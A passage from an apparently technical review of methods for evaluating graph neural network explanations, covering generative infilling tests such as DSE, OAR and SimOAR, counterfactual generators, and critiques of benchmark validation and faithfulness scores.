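To remove untruthful counterfactuals, Teufel and colleagues estimated the model's uncertainty from three separately trained networks, each of which also predicted its own error. Discarding the uncertain cases raised the truthful share by 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on how they estimated uncertainty. The strictest limits raised it to 100% but left only about 5% of the counterfactuals. The filter depends on how well uncertainty predicts error. The correlation between the two was 0.58 for computed logP, 0.35 for measured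 solubility and 0.15 for measured lipophilicity, a property closely related to logP.

An untruthful counterfactual can still correctly explain the model, since it shows how the model responds to a possible molecule. It becomes a problem when a chemist takes it as advice about the substance, or when the model errs because the molecule is unlike anything in the training data. Some of the edits in the study had this second problem. For benzoic acid, the filter correctly removed a candidate with an added nitrogen-oxygen bond, which was unlike the training molecules. But it kept a candidate in which one carbon held two single-bonded oxygens, an equally uncommon arrangement, and the model's prediction for that molecule was badly wrong. Both candidates had passed the valence rules.

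## Using learned models of realistic graphs

Chemists can write down many of the rules that a molecule must obey, but nobody has a comparable list for Reddit threads, payment networks or graphs of the words in a sentence. To make realistic altered graphs in these domains, a tester has to learn what is realistic from examples, usually the GNN's own training graphs.

A learned model of realistic graphs aims to capture what researchers call the data manifold, the small region of all possible graphs where the real ones lie. A graph of 25 nodes, the average size in BA-2Motifs, has 300 possible edges, so there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> ways to connect the nodes. The model must use the dataset's 1,000 graphs to estimate which others are plausible. Testers have used such models to fill the gap left by a deletion and to give unrealistic altered graphs less weight.

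### Encoding and rebuilding a graph

The usual learned model is a graph autoencoder. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reconstruction-based Graph-Level Anomaly Detection*, describe the basic version. An encoder, itself a GNN, turns each node i into a short list of numbers z<sub>i</sub>. A decoder then tries to rebuild the edges from these lists alone. It gives each pair of nodes the edge probability

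$$p_{ij}=\sigma(z_i\cdot z_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

so two nodes probably share an edge if their lists point in the same direction. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the reconstruction error,

$$L=-\sum_{i,j}\big[A_{ij}\log p_{ij}+(1-A_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\big]$$

where A<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it does not. A real edge with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the error, and one with a predicted probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. After training on many similar graphs, the autoencoder should rebuild another graph of that kind well and a strange one badly.

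A variational graph autoencoder (VGAE) represents each node by a distribution with a mean and a spread, instead of one fixed list of numbers. Sampling a list for each node and decoding the lists produces a new graph, so the same kind of network can be used to generate graphs or to evaluate them.

### Filling in the rest of the graph

*Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an infilling test called DSE (Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation). Its first example comes from TR3, an artificial dataset of 3,000 random trees, each with a house, cycle or crane motif attached. A GNN that had correctly classified one graph as "house" gave that class a probability of only 0.21 when shown the house alone, but 0.70 when shown a different piece of the graph with less of the evidence. Across the dataset, the correct motif alone averaged 0.44,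 compared with 0.96 for whole graphs.

DSE keeps the explanation, generates many complete graphs around it, and averages the model's output over them. In one example, the input was a film review stored as a graph of words, and the explanation included "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny". The model's probability of "negative" was 0.385 for the explanation alone and averaged 0.913 over 50 generated graphs. Wu and colleagues also outline a necessity version, which generates graphs around what remains after the explanation is removed.

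The paper justifies the method with a causal argument. The aim is to measure the subgraph's effect on the output, but the shift away from the training distribution is a confounder, meaning that it influences both. In the paper's appendix, this confounder stands for the training data, the model's learned weights and the explainer, which together affect both the choice of subgraph and the model's output for it. Nobody can measure this confounder, so the usual statistical correction, which relies on measuring it, is unavailable.

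Front-door adjustment is a way around that problem. The textbook example is smoking. Suppose an unmeasured gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, and smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs. A researcher can combine the effect of smoking on tar with the effect of tar on cancer, and needs no data on the gene. In DSE, the subgraph S takes the place of smoking, the completed graph G* takes the place of tar, and the output Y takes the place of cancer:

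$$P(Y\mid do(S))=\sum_{G^*}P(G^*\mid S)\sum_{S'}P(Y\mid G^*,S')\,P(S')$$

The notation do(S) means that the tester sets the subgraph by choice, and S′ runs over all the subgraphs that could have occurred.

For a generated completion of the subgraph to work, the subgraph must affect the output only through the completed graph, which must preserve the subgraph's evidence. The distribution shift must also have no influence of its own on the completed graph. Wu and colleagues meet this last condition by requiring the generated graphs to follow the data distribution.

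A fixed GNN's output depends only on the graph it receives, so P(Y | G*, S′) is the same for every S′ and the inner sum equals P(Y | G*). The formula then reduces to the average output over the generated graphs. Wu and colleagues present the inner sum as an advantage over FIDO, an infilling method for images, but the two calculations give the same answer when they use the same fixed model and generator. A poor generator can therefore still distort the score, despite the causal argument.

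### How good the generated graphs are

The generator in DSE is a VGAE with two additions. A second network learns to tell generated graphs from real ones, and the generator trains against it. An extra term in the training objective gives graphs of the same class similar representations.

Filling in around the correct motif should bring the model's output back to its level for whole graphs. On TR3, it raised the average probability from 0.44 to 0.60, about a third of the way to 0.96. On MNIST superpixels, which are graphs made from images of handwritten digits, it raised the average from 0.41 to 0.55, a quarter of the way to 0.98. An ordinary VGAE did much worse and lowered the average probability on MNIST to 0.21.

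Wu and colleagues point out that some of the generated sentences are ungrammatical because the generator had limited training data. The generator can also add edges only between nodes already in the explanation. Given an NO<sub>2</sub> group, it could connect the three atoms differently but could not add the other atoms of a molecule.

Even so, DSE ranked six explainers much better than the usual sufficiency test, which runs the model on the explanations alone. The reference ranking used precision, the share of an explainer's selected edges that belong to the correct explanation. DSE's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with it on both TR3 and MNIST, while the usual test's had 0.01 on TR3 and −0.14 on MNIST. On TR3, the GNN had labelled many different fragments "cycle". For the film reviews, where 70 volunteers chose the best explanations, the improvement was small, from 0.66 to 0.71.

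The MNIST ranking is more fragile than its correlation suggests. The six explainers' DSE scores all lie between 10.8% and 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so the generated graphs had lost nearly all the evidence for the original digit. DSE was also weak at scoring individual explanations. For GNNExplainer on MNIST, the correlation between score and precision rose from −0.11 to only 0.17.

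### Weighting altered graphs by realism

Fang and colleagues' test, OAR (out-of-distribution-resistant adversarial robustness), keeps most of the original graph so that there is little to fill in. If an explanation contains the evidence for a prediction, changes elsewhere in the graph should hardly affect that prediction.

Research on adversarial attacks suggests one way to measure this, which is to count the fewest changes outside the explanation that flip the prediction. But that minimum is hard to find, and for a good explanation it may not exist, because no change elsewhere flips the prediction. Fang and colleagues therefore measure the average output after random changes:

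1. Train a VGAE on the dataset.
2. Hold the explanation fixed and delete a set number of the other edges at random. Repeat this M times.
3. For each altered graph G′<sub>m</sub>, record the GNN's output for the original class and the VGAE's reconstruction error L<sub>m</sub>.
4. Average the outputs, giving less weight to graphs with a high error.

$$\mathrm{OAR}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,f(G'_m)_y,\qquad w_m=\frac{1/L_m}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}1/L_k}$$

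Their definition also allows added edges, but the published algorithm only deletes them.

Suppose a model gives a molecule a "toxic" probability of 0.90, and the test produces three altered versions (all figures invented):

| Altered graph | Reconstruction error | 1 / error | Weight | "Toxic" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Second | 50 | 0.020 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
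| Third | 200 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The weighted average is 0.45 + 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.80, close to the original 0.90, so the explanation scores well. A plain average would be 0.67, because the third graph would count as much as the others. In Fang and colleagues' examples, molecules with a broken carbon ring get lower weights.

### Six explainers on four datasets

Fang and colleagues used each test to rank six explainers, then compared each ranking with one based on recall, the share of the correct explanation's edges that an explainer found. BA3 and TR3 are artificial datasets, and the other two are MNIST superpixels and Mutagenicity. SimOAR, in the last row, is a simpler version of OAR without the autoencoder.

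| Test | BA3 | TR3 | MNIST | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| DSE | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| OAR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SimOAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The paper calls these figures Kendall correlations, which would normally be 0 for guessing. But they behave as the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that a test puts in the same order as recall does, so guessing gives 0.5. OAR ordered at least 14 of the 15 pairs correctly on every dataset. Ordinary deletion was only moderately better than guessing on three datasets and was worse than guessing on MNIST.

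On MNIST, DSE ordered only 3 of the 15 pairs correctly, although Wu and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.94. The two studies used partly different explainers and different reference measures. The DSE scores in the earlier study were also so close together that small changes in the set-up could easily reorder the explainers.

Some of the printed ranks don't match the printed scores. On MNIST, for example, Grad-CAM has a recall of 44.4% but ranks below a plain gradient method with 44.0%. Recalculating from the scores shifts a few entries by one pair, and on MNIST it gives 0.87 for OAR and 1.00 for SimOAR. OAR and SimOAR still beat DSE and ordinary deletion on every dataset, but it is less certain which of the two is better.

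Because six explainers are a small sample, Fang and colleagues also scored random connected subgraphs with known recall. The OAR and SimOAR scores tended to rise with recall, while scores from the other two tests were lower for subgraphs that contained most of the correct explanation.

The results for single explanations are weaker. On four node-classification datasets, the agreement between score and recall was 0.44 to 0.56 for OAR, 0.34 to 0.41 for DSE and 0.30 to 0.41 for ordinary deletion. If chance is 0.5 here too, OAR performs about as well as guessing, although explanations with equal recall may lower the figures. OAR seems more useful for comparing explainers over many graphs than for judging one explanation.

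### Leaving out the autoencoder

Fang and colleagues noticed that altered graphs with the same number of deletions usually had similar reconstruction errors. Such graphs get nearly equal weights, so the weighted average is close to a plain one. SimOAR therefore drops the autoencoder, keeps the number of deletions small and takes the plain average. It closely resembles the robust sufficiency score by Zheng and colleagues, which also keeps the explanation and deletes a few other edges at random.

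SimOAR is faster than OAR, though still slower than a single run on the explanation:

| Test | Time per graph (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 0.10–0.15 |
| SimOAR | 0.65–1.03 |
| OAR | 1.16–1.78 |
| DSE | 1.60–2.12 |

These times seem to exclude autoencoder training, which took 93.7% of OAR's total running time on the 70,000 MNIST graphs. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR over OAR as the general replacement for deletion tests.

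### Accidental pairings

A generator learns which parts of a graph tend to occur together, including those that do so only by coincidence. According to Fang and colleagues, molecules in Mutagenicity that contain harmless chlorine always contain the mutagenic amino group (NH<sub>2</sub>) too. If an explainer wrongly selects the chlorine, a generator is likely to add an amino group when it fills in the rest of the molecule. The GNN then outputs "mutagenic", and the evaluation attributes that prediction to the chlorine.

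A better generator would not fix this, because the pairing is real in the data. The term P(G* | S) in the DSE formula describes the graphs that usually surround the chlorine, so the average shows what the model outputs for typical molecules containing chlorine, not whether the model uses the chlorine. DiffLinker and other chemical generators that learn from real molecules could introduce the same bias.

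OAR doesn't generate graphs, which removes most of the problem, but some of it could return through the weights. If chlorine always comes with an amino group in the training data, a molecule that has lost its amino group but kept its chlorine is unusual. The autoencoder may give this molecule a high error, and the test may then give it a low weight, even though it is the altered graph that would reveal the mistake.

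Keeping most of the graph can also give a wrong explanation a high score. Suppose a molecule has 30 bonds and the model relies on an amino group with three bonds, but an explainer selects only the carbon–chlorine bond. If the test deletes 3 of the other 29 bonds at random, the amino group stays intact in 71% of samples. If the model's probability is 0.95 with the group intact and 0.20 with it broken, the wrong explanation scores about 0.73 in SimOAR and the correct one scores 0.95. The correct explanation still ranks higher, but a tester who saw only the 0.73 might think the carbon–chlorine bond was a decent explanation.

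### Trusting a second opaque model

A tester who doesn't understand the GNN now also has to trust an equally opaque autoencoder. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this concern but reply that SimOAR avoids it. SimOAR replaces the autoencoder with a rule that anyone can inspect, and it still performs better than the older tests. That is a good defence of SimOAR, but it does little to defend OAR because it implies that the learned model doesn't add much. SimOAR's only check on realism is that it makes few deletions, and deleting one bond can be enough to break a ring.

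The autoencoder can also misjudge which graphs are realistic. Kim and colleagues trained a graph autoencoder on ten-node graphs made up of two communities, where two nodes had an edge with probability 0.7 if they belonged to the same community and 0.3 if they didn't. It then reconstructed graphs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 more accurately than the graphs it had trained on. The researchers call this a reconstruction flip. It also occurred when they trained on rings with a stray node attached and tested on a ring without one.

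They argue, with a proof for a simplified autoencoder, that the network learns a general pattern from training and that graphs with a stronger form of this pattern are easier to rebuild. As expected, the error was higher when the new graphs had a different pattern altogether, such as rings after training on communities. The mean error can also fail to reflect other differences. For example, two graphs with very different numbers of edges had mean errors of 0.6622 and 0.6627.

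OAR bases its weights on this kind of error. Deleting a graph's irregular edges could leave an exaggerated version of the usual pattern, and OAR would then give the altered graph more weight even though nothing like it occurs in the data.

Symmetry causes another problem for the simple decoder. In benzene, all six carbons have the same features and surroundings, so the encoder gives them identical lists. The dot product of a list with itself is never negative, so every pair of carbons gets the same edge probability of at least 0.5, although only 6 of the 15 pairs are bonded. The decoder therefore rebuilds one of the most common structures in chemistry badly, which means that a high error doesn't prove that a graph is unrealistic. In larger molecules, side groups reduce the problem by making the carbons' surroundings differ.

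### Generating graphs during the search

Explainers such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer also rely on the model's output for partial graphs when they search for an explanation. Several newer explainers run the model on more realistic graphs instead.

*MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) fills in the missing part of the graph with part of another real graph. It picks the second graph at random, removes that graph's own explanation, and joins the rest to the explanation under test with a few random edges. It then searches for an explanation that preserves the prediction in the mixed graph. CoGE also uses real training graphs, but only for comparison.

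Zhang and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that an explainer scores a random correct edge above a random incorrect one. Mixing raised PGExplainer's AUC on BA-2Motifs from 0.68 to 0.92. On molecules, the AUC rose only from 0.84 to 0.87, well within the variation between runs.

The method assumes that an explanation and its surroundings are independent, and therefore that any explanation fits any remainder. Chlorine and the amino group are a counterexample, and the method joins the two parts with random edges, without regard to valence. It also relies on the explainer to remove all the evidence from the second graph. Any evidence the explainer misses stays in the remainder and ends up in the mixture.

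ProxyExplainer, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, generates new surroundings for an explanation. It uses one autoencoder to reconstruct the explanation and a variational autoencoder to produce a varied copy of the rest of the same graph. It then adds the two outputs to form a proxy graph and runs the model being explained on it. Training alternates between the explainer and the generator.

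On the mutagenicity molecules, ProxyExplainer reached an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for MixupExplainer. On Benzene, ProxyExplainer reached 0.85 and MixupExplainer reached 0.61, which was lower than the 0.79 PGExplainer reached without any mixing. The paper attributes MixupExplainer's poor result to its independence assumption.

The proxy graphs were also closer to real molecules than the correct explanations alone were, with a total distance of 0.32 instead of 1.03. This distance compares statistics such as the number of edges per node and the frequency of triangles, so it can be small even if many of the graphs break the rules of valence. ProxyExplainer also has to vary the rest of the graph by the right amount. If the proxy graph copies the rest too closely, it keeps any evidence that the explanation missed, so the prediction stays the same even when the explanation is poor.

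D4Explainer searches for counterfactuals. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, use a diffusion model, a generator that learns to undo random noise. They flip edges on and off at random until little of the original graph is left, and train a network to recover a clean graph from the noisy versions. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{dist}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{cf}$$

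The first term keeps the result close to the original graph, and the second rewards a lower probability for the original class. The number α sets the balance between the two.

D4Explainer can add edges as well as delete them, so it can add the evidence for another class. In one dataset, the classes are "tree" and "cycle". D4Explainer added the edges that completed a cycle, while CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes edges, could change a prediction to "cycle" without producing one.

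The paper compared explainers by limiting the share of edges each could change and averaging the rate of changed predictions over limits from 0 to 30%. D4Explainer had the highest average on seven of eight datasets. On the BBBP molecules it reached 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the next best method. However, D4Explainer works only with the presence or absence of edges, so it cannot distinguish single bonds from double bonds, as correct valence requires.

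### Newer generators

Researchers have continued to work on both better generators and models that need no generator. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) retrains a substitute GNN on weighted graphs so that it can handle the partial edges that explainers produce. This avoids the generator, but the substitute is again a different model from the one being explained. According to *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), evaluations of GNN explanations still often neglect the problem of out-of-distribution graphs.

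*Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2025) trained a diffusion model whose output can be steered towards a chosen class or property value. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) extended it into GDCE-I, which can change atom and bond types as well as add and delete edges.

GDCE-I keeps its edits small by reusing randomness. It adds noise to the original molecule step by step, then computes which random draws would make the generator reverse those steps and reproduce the molecule exactly. Running the generator again with the same draws but a different target class changes the parts that depend on the class and tends to leave the rest unchanged. A setting controls how much of the original structure the method preserves.

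Bechtoldt and Bender also argue that a realistic counterfactual can still be misleading. Even among graphs that could occur, a GNN's output may change abruptly for reasons peculiar to that network, and a search for the smallest edit tends to find these abrupt changes. They therefore train a second network to imitate the first and count how many of the edits that change the first network's prediction also change the second's. Across four datasets, GDCE-I did best by a large margin on their set of measures, which covers this agreement and the size of the edits.

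Agreement between two networks is good evidence that an edit matters for the task. It is weaker evidence about the network a user wants to understand, because that network may change its prediction because of one odd bond even if no other network does.

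## How the tests themselves are checked

If an edit also changes the class a second network predicts, the edit probably matters for the task, but the first network may still have relied on something else. Checks on deletion tests have the same weakness. Researchers usually rank explanations with the new test, rank them again by how closely they match planted motifs or human annotations, and accept the test if the two rankings agree. The near-perfect correlations for robust fidelity and the 14 or 15 correctly ordered pairs out of 15 for OAR both come from such comparisons.

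Checking a deletion test against the motif is circular, because the test is supposed to find out what the model used, and the comparison assumes that the model used the motif. If the assumption is true, the motif alone is enough to judge explanations on that dataset. If it is false, a test that agrees with the motif is wrong about the model. It is reasonable to try out a test on artificial data before using it on real data without known answers, but only if someone has shown that the model uses the motif in the artificial data.

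### Duplicated evidence

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that a trained GNN may not use the edges that a benchmark counts as correct, in which case no explainer could find those edges by studying the model. One cause is redundant evidence, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) also discusses.

A molecule has two NO<sub>2</sub> groups, and a model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95 if at least one group is intact and 0.10 otherwise (the numbers are invented). The benchmark counts the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in each group as correct, four in all.

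| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid- | Correct bonds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole group | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| One bond from each group | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2 of 4 |
| Both groups | 0.85 | 0 | 4 of 4 |

Deleting one whole group doesn't change the prediction, because the other group is enough to produce it. An explanation made up of one whole group therefore gets the worst necessity score and the best sufficiency score, while one made up of a bond from each group gets the reverse. The benchmark gives both explanations the same mark, although only the whole group could produce the prediction.

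A model may also use only one of two available cues. Suppose every graph in one class contains both a house and a five-node ring, and the model has learned to detect only the house. An explainer that returns the house explains the model perfectly but finds only 6 of the 11 edges labelled as correct in the benchmark. Deleting the ring again leaves the prediction unchanged, but here its necessity score of zero is right because the model doesn't use the ring.

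### Models that solve the task another way

With two classes, a model needs evidence for only one of them. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) presents a GNN whose rules people can read. Each node is in one of ten states instead of carrying a long list of numbers, and after training, a decision tree replaces each small network inside the GNN. On BA-2Motifs, the model learned to detect houses and treated rings as "not a house". An explainer that leaves out the ring's edges is then correct but gets a lower score, as may have happened with the cycles in CYCLIQ.

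On Tree-Cycle, the model found ring nodes by looking for nodes with two neighbours. This works because nearly every node in a binary tree has either three neighbours or one. On PROTEINS, a dataset where the task is to recognize enzymes, the model counted the nodes that represented certain chemical structures and ignored how they were connected, so deleting edges could not reveal its rule.

These cases show that the datasets permit shortcuts, but an ordinary GNN might not learn the same ones. Still, there are signs of shortcuts in ordinary GNNs. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates graphs that a trained GNN assigns to a given class. For a class defined by a motif of four fully connected nodes, the generated graphs did not match the motif. The paper speculates that the GNN relied only on whether each node had three neighbours of a different colour, and suggests that it "might be cheating".

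An explainer can also match the motif when it shouldn't. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) created MixMotif, a dataset in which they controlled how often each motif appears with a particular type of surrounding graph. They trained one GNN on data where the motif and surroundings were unrelated, and another on data where the surroundings helped to predict the motif. An explainer should reveal that the second GNN is biased. PGExplainer gave much the same explanations for both GNNs, and because these were still close to the motif, it scored well on the usual measure despite missing the bias.

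The experiment is useful partly because it needs only two models whose explanations should differ, not a correct explanation for either. Chaszczewicz describes a similar check on images, in which Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random ones or trained it on random labels. Most of the explanation methods they tried still produced similar pictures. But Chaszczewicz cautions that the result depends on the combination of method, network and task, so a failed check does not prove that a method always ignores the model.

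Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, which presents the benchmark GraphXAI, adds that a weak model may use an entirely different rationale from the one that determines the labels. It also points out that on some datasets, choosing a random node or edge can recover the correct explanation. A high score on those datasets is therefore little evidence that an explainer is good.

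Human annotations have the same problem. As *BAGEL* notes, a poor match can come from the explainer or from a model that uses cues no person would choose, and the score does not show which. A good match can also mislead, because Azzolin and colleagues (2026) trained GNNs to give explanations very close to the human answer while relying on attributes outside those explanations.

### Making a known explanation worse

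Many researchers test a score by degrading a correct explanation step by step, as Zheng and colleagues did for robust fidelity. This gives them hundreds of explanations of graded quality, instead of the output of about six explainers, and shows whether the score responds to missing edges. If a score fails this test on a model known to use the motif, the score is faulty.

A perfect correlation does not show that the model uses the whole motif. Suppose a motif has six edges and the model uses only three of them. An explanation that keeps a random four of the six contains two of the used edges on average, and one that keeps a random two contains one. Any score that rises with the number of used edges will, on average, rank these explanations in the expected order. The correlation is then perfect even though half of the "correct" explanation is irrelevant to the model.

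A bad result is ambiguous too. When fidelity scores were better for worse explanations of the GIN on Tree-Grid, either the scores had failed or the model did not use most of the grid.

The damage is also mild, because random deletions and additions leave explanations partly right, whereas a real explainer may select a plausible but irrelevant part of the graph with high confidence. Azzolin and colleagues object that neither this procedure nor a comparison with motifs checks whether a score can detect an explanation known to be wrong.

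### Tasks that control what the model uses

To address their own criticism, Faber and colleagues designed new benchmarks on which a model can hardly succeed without using the intended evidence. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) uses two of them.

In Negative Evidence, the model predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The GNN has one linear layer that sums its messages, with no constant term, and it reaches perfect accuracy. Suppose its raw score for "blue" is the number of blue neighbours minus the number of red. A node with seven blue and five red neighbours scores 2. Deleting the blue edges lowers the score to −5, and deleting the red edges raises it to 7. The necessity scores are therefore 7 for the blue edges and −5 for the red. A tester who looks only for high values would discard the red edges, although each one affects the score as much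 as a blue edge does.

On a version with more classes, GNNExplainer kept only the edges that supported the prediction. Edge gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each edge, recovered evidence both for and against it. The correct explanation here comes from the model's arithmetic, so the comparison isn't circular.

In Infection, the model predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the path between them. The 2025 paper tested only nodes with a single correct path, which rules out duplicated evidence. The network has four layers, so the argument that it uses the path is less direct than for the linear model. The answer "three steps" also depends on no infected node being closer, and no edge on the path represents that.

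These benchmarks give much more conclusive results than BA-2Motifs does, but their tasks are very simple. A deletion test that works on them could still fail on molecules, where the output for an altered graph is less reliable.

### Scores that are not interchangeable

If two tests measured the same thing, checking one would say something about the other. In their 2025 paper on faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model, Azzolin and colleagues write most of the existing scores in a common form. For sufficiency it is

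$$\mathrm{Suf}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_S}\big[d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)\big]$$

where d measures the change in the output and p<sub>S</sub> says which altered graphs G′ the test uses, all of them containing the explanation S. The necessity form alters the explanation and keeps the rest. They prove that, for some models and graphs, changing only the choice of altered graphs can move the score across its whole range.

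In the coloured graphs, for example, the label depends on whether red or blue nodes are more common. An explanation consisting of the irrelevant green node passes any test that deletes only edges, but fails if the test deletes enough nodes of the majority colour to flip the prediction.

They also measured the effect on three GNNs that select a subgraph and predict from it. The artificial dataset Motif2 has test graphs that resemble the training graphs and others that don't. The table gives sufficiency scores, rescaled so that 100 is best:

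| Test graphs | Changes outside the explanation | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training graphs | Swap the surroundings or delete edges | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| Like the training graphs | Delete a fixed number of edges | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| Unlike the training graphs | Swap the surroundings or delete edges | 83 | 76 | 85 |
| Unlike the training graphs | Delete a fixed number of edges | 88 | 79 | 86 |

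The ranking of the models changes from row to row, but many of the gaps are small. In the first two rows, the scores for LECI and GSAT had standard deviations of 1 to 3 points over five training runs, so the change in their order could be noise. CIGA's rise from 65 to 85 is less likely to be noise, and it comes from changing the set of test graphs.

Single values are also hard to interpret because they lack a natural reference, as Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) note in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* They compared the explanations of several such GNNs with random subgraphs of the same size. On the BBBP molecules, the random subgraphs scored better than explanations from the GISST model on both necessity (0.20 against 0.16, where higher is better) and sufficiency (0.21 against 0.29, where lower is better). On BA-2Motifs, another model's explanations were far more sufficient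 than random subgraphs (0.21 against 0.57) but about equally necessary (0.58 against 0.56).

A random baseline requires no planted motif and is easy to run, so there is little reason to leave it out. It only sets a minimum for comparison, though, and in GInX-Eval random selection did about as well as the correct explanation on most datasets.

Requiring a perfect score doesn't solve the problem either. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. They prove that for injective GNNs, which give different inputs different internal states, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph. Deleting any edge shifts the probability at least slightly, perhaps from 0.900 to 0.899, so the explanation must include every edge. For a node's label, it is the entire neighbourhood within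 reach of the network's layers. In both cases, the explanation doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

### A minimal explanation with zero faithfulness

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trivial explanation, defined as the smallest subgraph that gets the original label on its own, can get the lowest possible faithfulness score. Under idealized assumptions, including perfect accuracy, several popular training methods for self-explainable GNNs favour these explanations.

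With Δ equal to 1 if an alteration changes the label and 0 if it does not, they define

$$\mathrm{Suf}=e^{-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]},\qquad \mathrm{Nec}=1-e^{-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]},\qquad \mathrm{Faith}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Suf}\cdot\mathrm{Nec}}{\mathrm{Suf}+\mathrm{Nec}}$$

Suf is measured by altering the graph outside the explanation, and Nec by altering it inside. If a classifier answers "yes" whenever a graph has at least one edge, any single edge of a 20-edge graph is a trivial explanation. Changing the rest of the graph cannot undo the "yes", so Suf is 1. Deleting the chosen edge leaves 19 others, so the label stays the same and Nec is 0. Faithfulness is therefore 0. Only an explanation that contains all 20 edges has a Nec above 0.

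The problem in this example is purely duplicated evidence. The classifier is right about every graph, so better generators, retraining or chemical rules would not help. The score is low because of how it is defined. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants, since one edge is enough to justify the answer "yes", but the answer changes only if all 20 are removed.

The paper also uses prime implicants, which are stricter than trivial explanations. A prime implicant is a minimal subgraph that keeps the label no matter which other parts of the graph someone adds back. Consider a triangle and a classifier that outputs "yes" if no node is isolated. One edge with its two nodes is a trivial explanation, because the classifier outputs "yes" for it alone. But adding back the third node without its edges changes the output to "no". A prime implicant therefore needs two edges, which cover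 all three nodes. The ordinary sufficiency score tests only the explanation alone, so it would not distinguish these two explanations.

An explanation has a necessity score above zero only if it overlaps every prime implicant in the graph. In the molecule with two NO<sub>2</sub> groups, each group is a prime implicant. An explanation that consists of one whole group scores zero because it does not overlap the other group. An explanation with one bond from each group overlaps both.

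### Explanations known to be wrong

Azzolin and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark around information that a model could not have used, which is sometimes easy to prove even though it is hard to prove what a model used. They worked with self-explainable GNNs, in which one part selects a few nodes and another predicts from them. They chose nodes that occur in every graph regardless of its class, such as background pixels in images of digits or punctuation in sentences. They then trained each GNN to predict the label while giving high importance to the nodes chosen for that label and low importance to all others.

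The first part can compute the answer from the whole graph and encode it in its choice of nodes, for instance by selecting a green node for "red" and a violet node for "blue". Every graph contains both colours, so their presence cannot explain the model's accuracy. The training usually lowered accuracy only slightly. One architecture reached 79.6% accuracy on molecules, compared with 80.6% after ordinary training.

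The table gives the percentage of these wrong explanations that each test rejected, as a range across three architectures, so higher is better:

| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Fid- | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Ordinary Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fid- | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swapping the surroundings | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
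| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Ordinary Fid- can miss a wrong explanation. Suppose the model predicts "red" whenever there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the explanation consists of only the green node. That node alone gives zero red and zero blue nodes, so the model still predicts "red" and the explanation passes.

The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) is their own proposal. It keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the original graph, and records the largest change in the output. For example, in a graph with seven blue nodes and five red ones, keeping the violet node and all the red nodes but only four of the blue ones flips the answer, so the explanation fails. In principle EST covers every graph between the explanation and the original, as the condition for a prime implicant also does, but in practice it tries a sample.

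A high rejection rate alone doesn't show that a test works, because a test that rejected everything would score 100%. EST also looks for the largest change, so a single unreliable output can make it reject a good explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to let a wrong explanation pass. There is some evidence that EST does not reject everything. Of two GNNs trained in the ordinary way on digits, one produced explanations that highlighted the digit, and EST rejected only 2.4% of them. The other produced explanations that highlighted the background, and EST rejected 99.5%, so useless explanations can arise without anyone planting them.

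EST cannot detect irrelevant parts of an explanation. One GNN returned entire sentences as explanations, and EST rejected none of them. The benchmark avoids assuming that a model uses the motif, but it covers only one kind of error in one family of models. A test that does well on it could still compare ordinary explainers poorly when their answers are all partly right.

### Choosing among criteria that disagree

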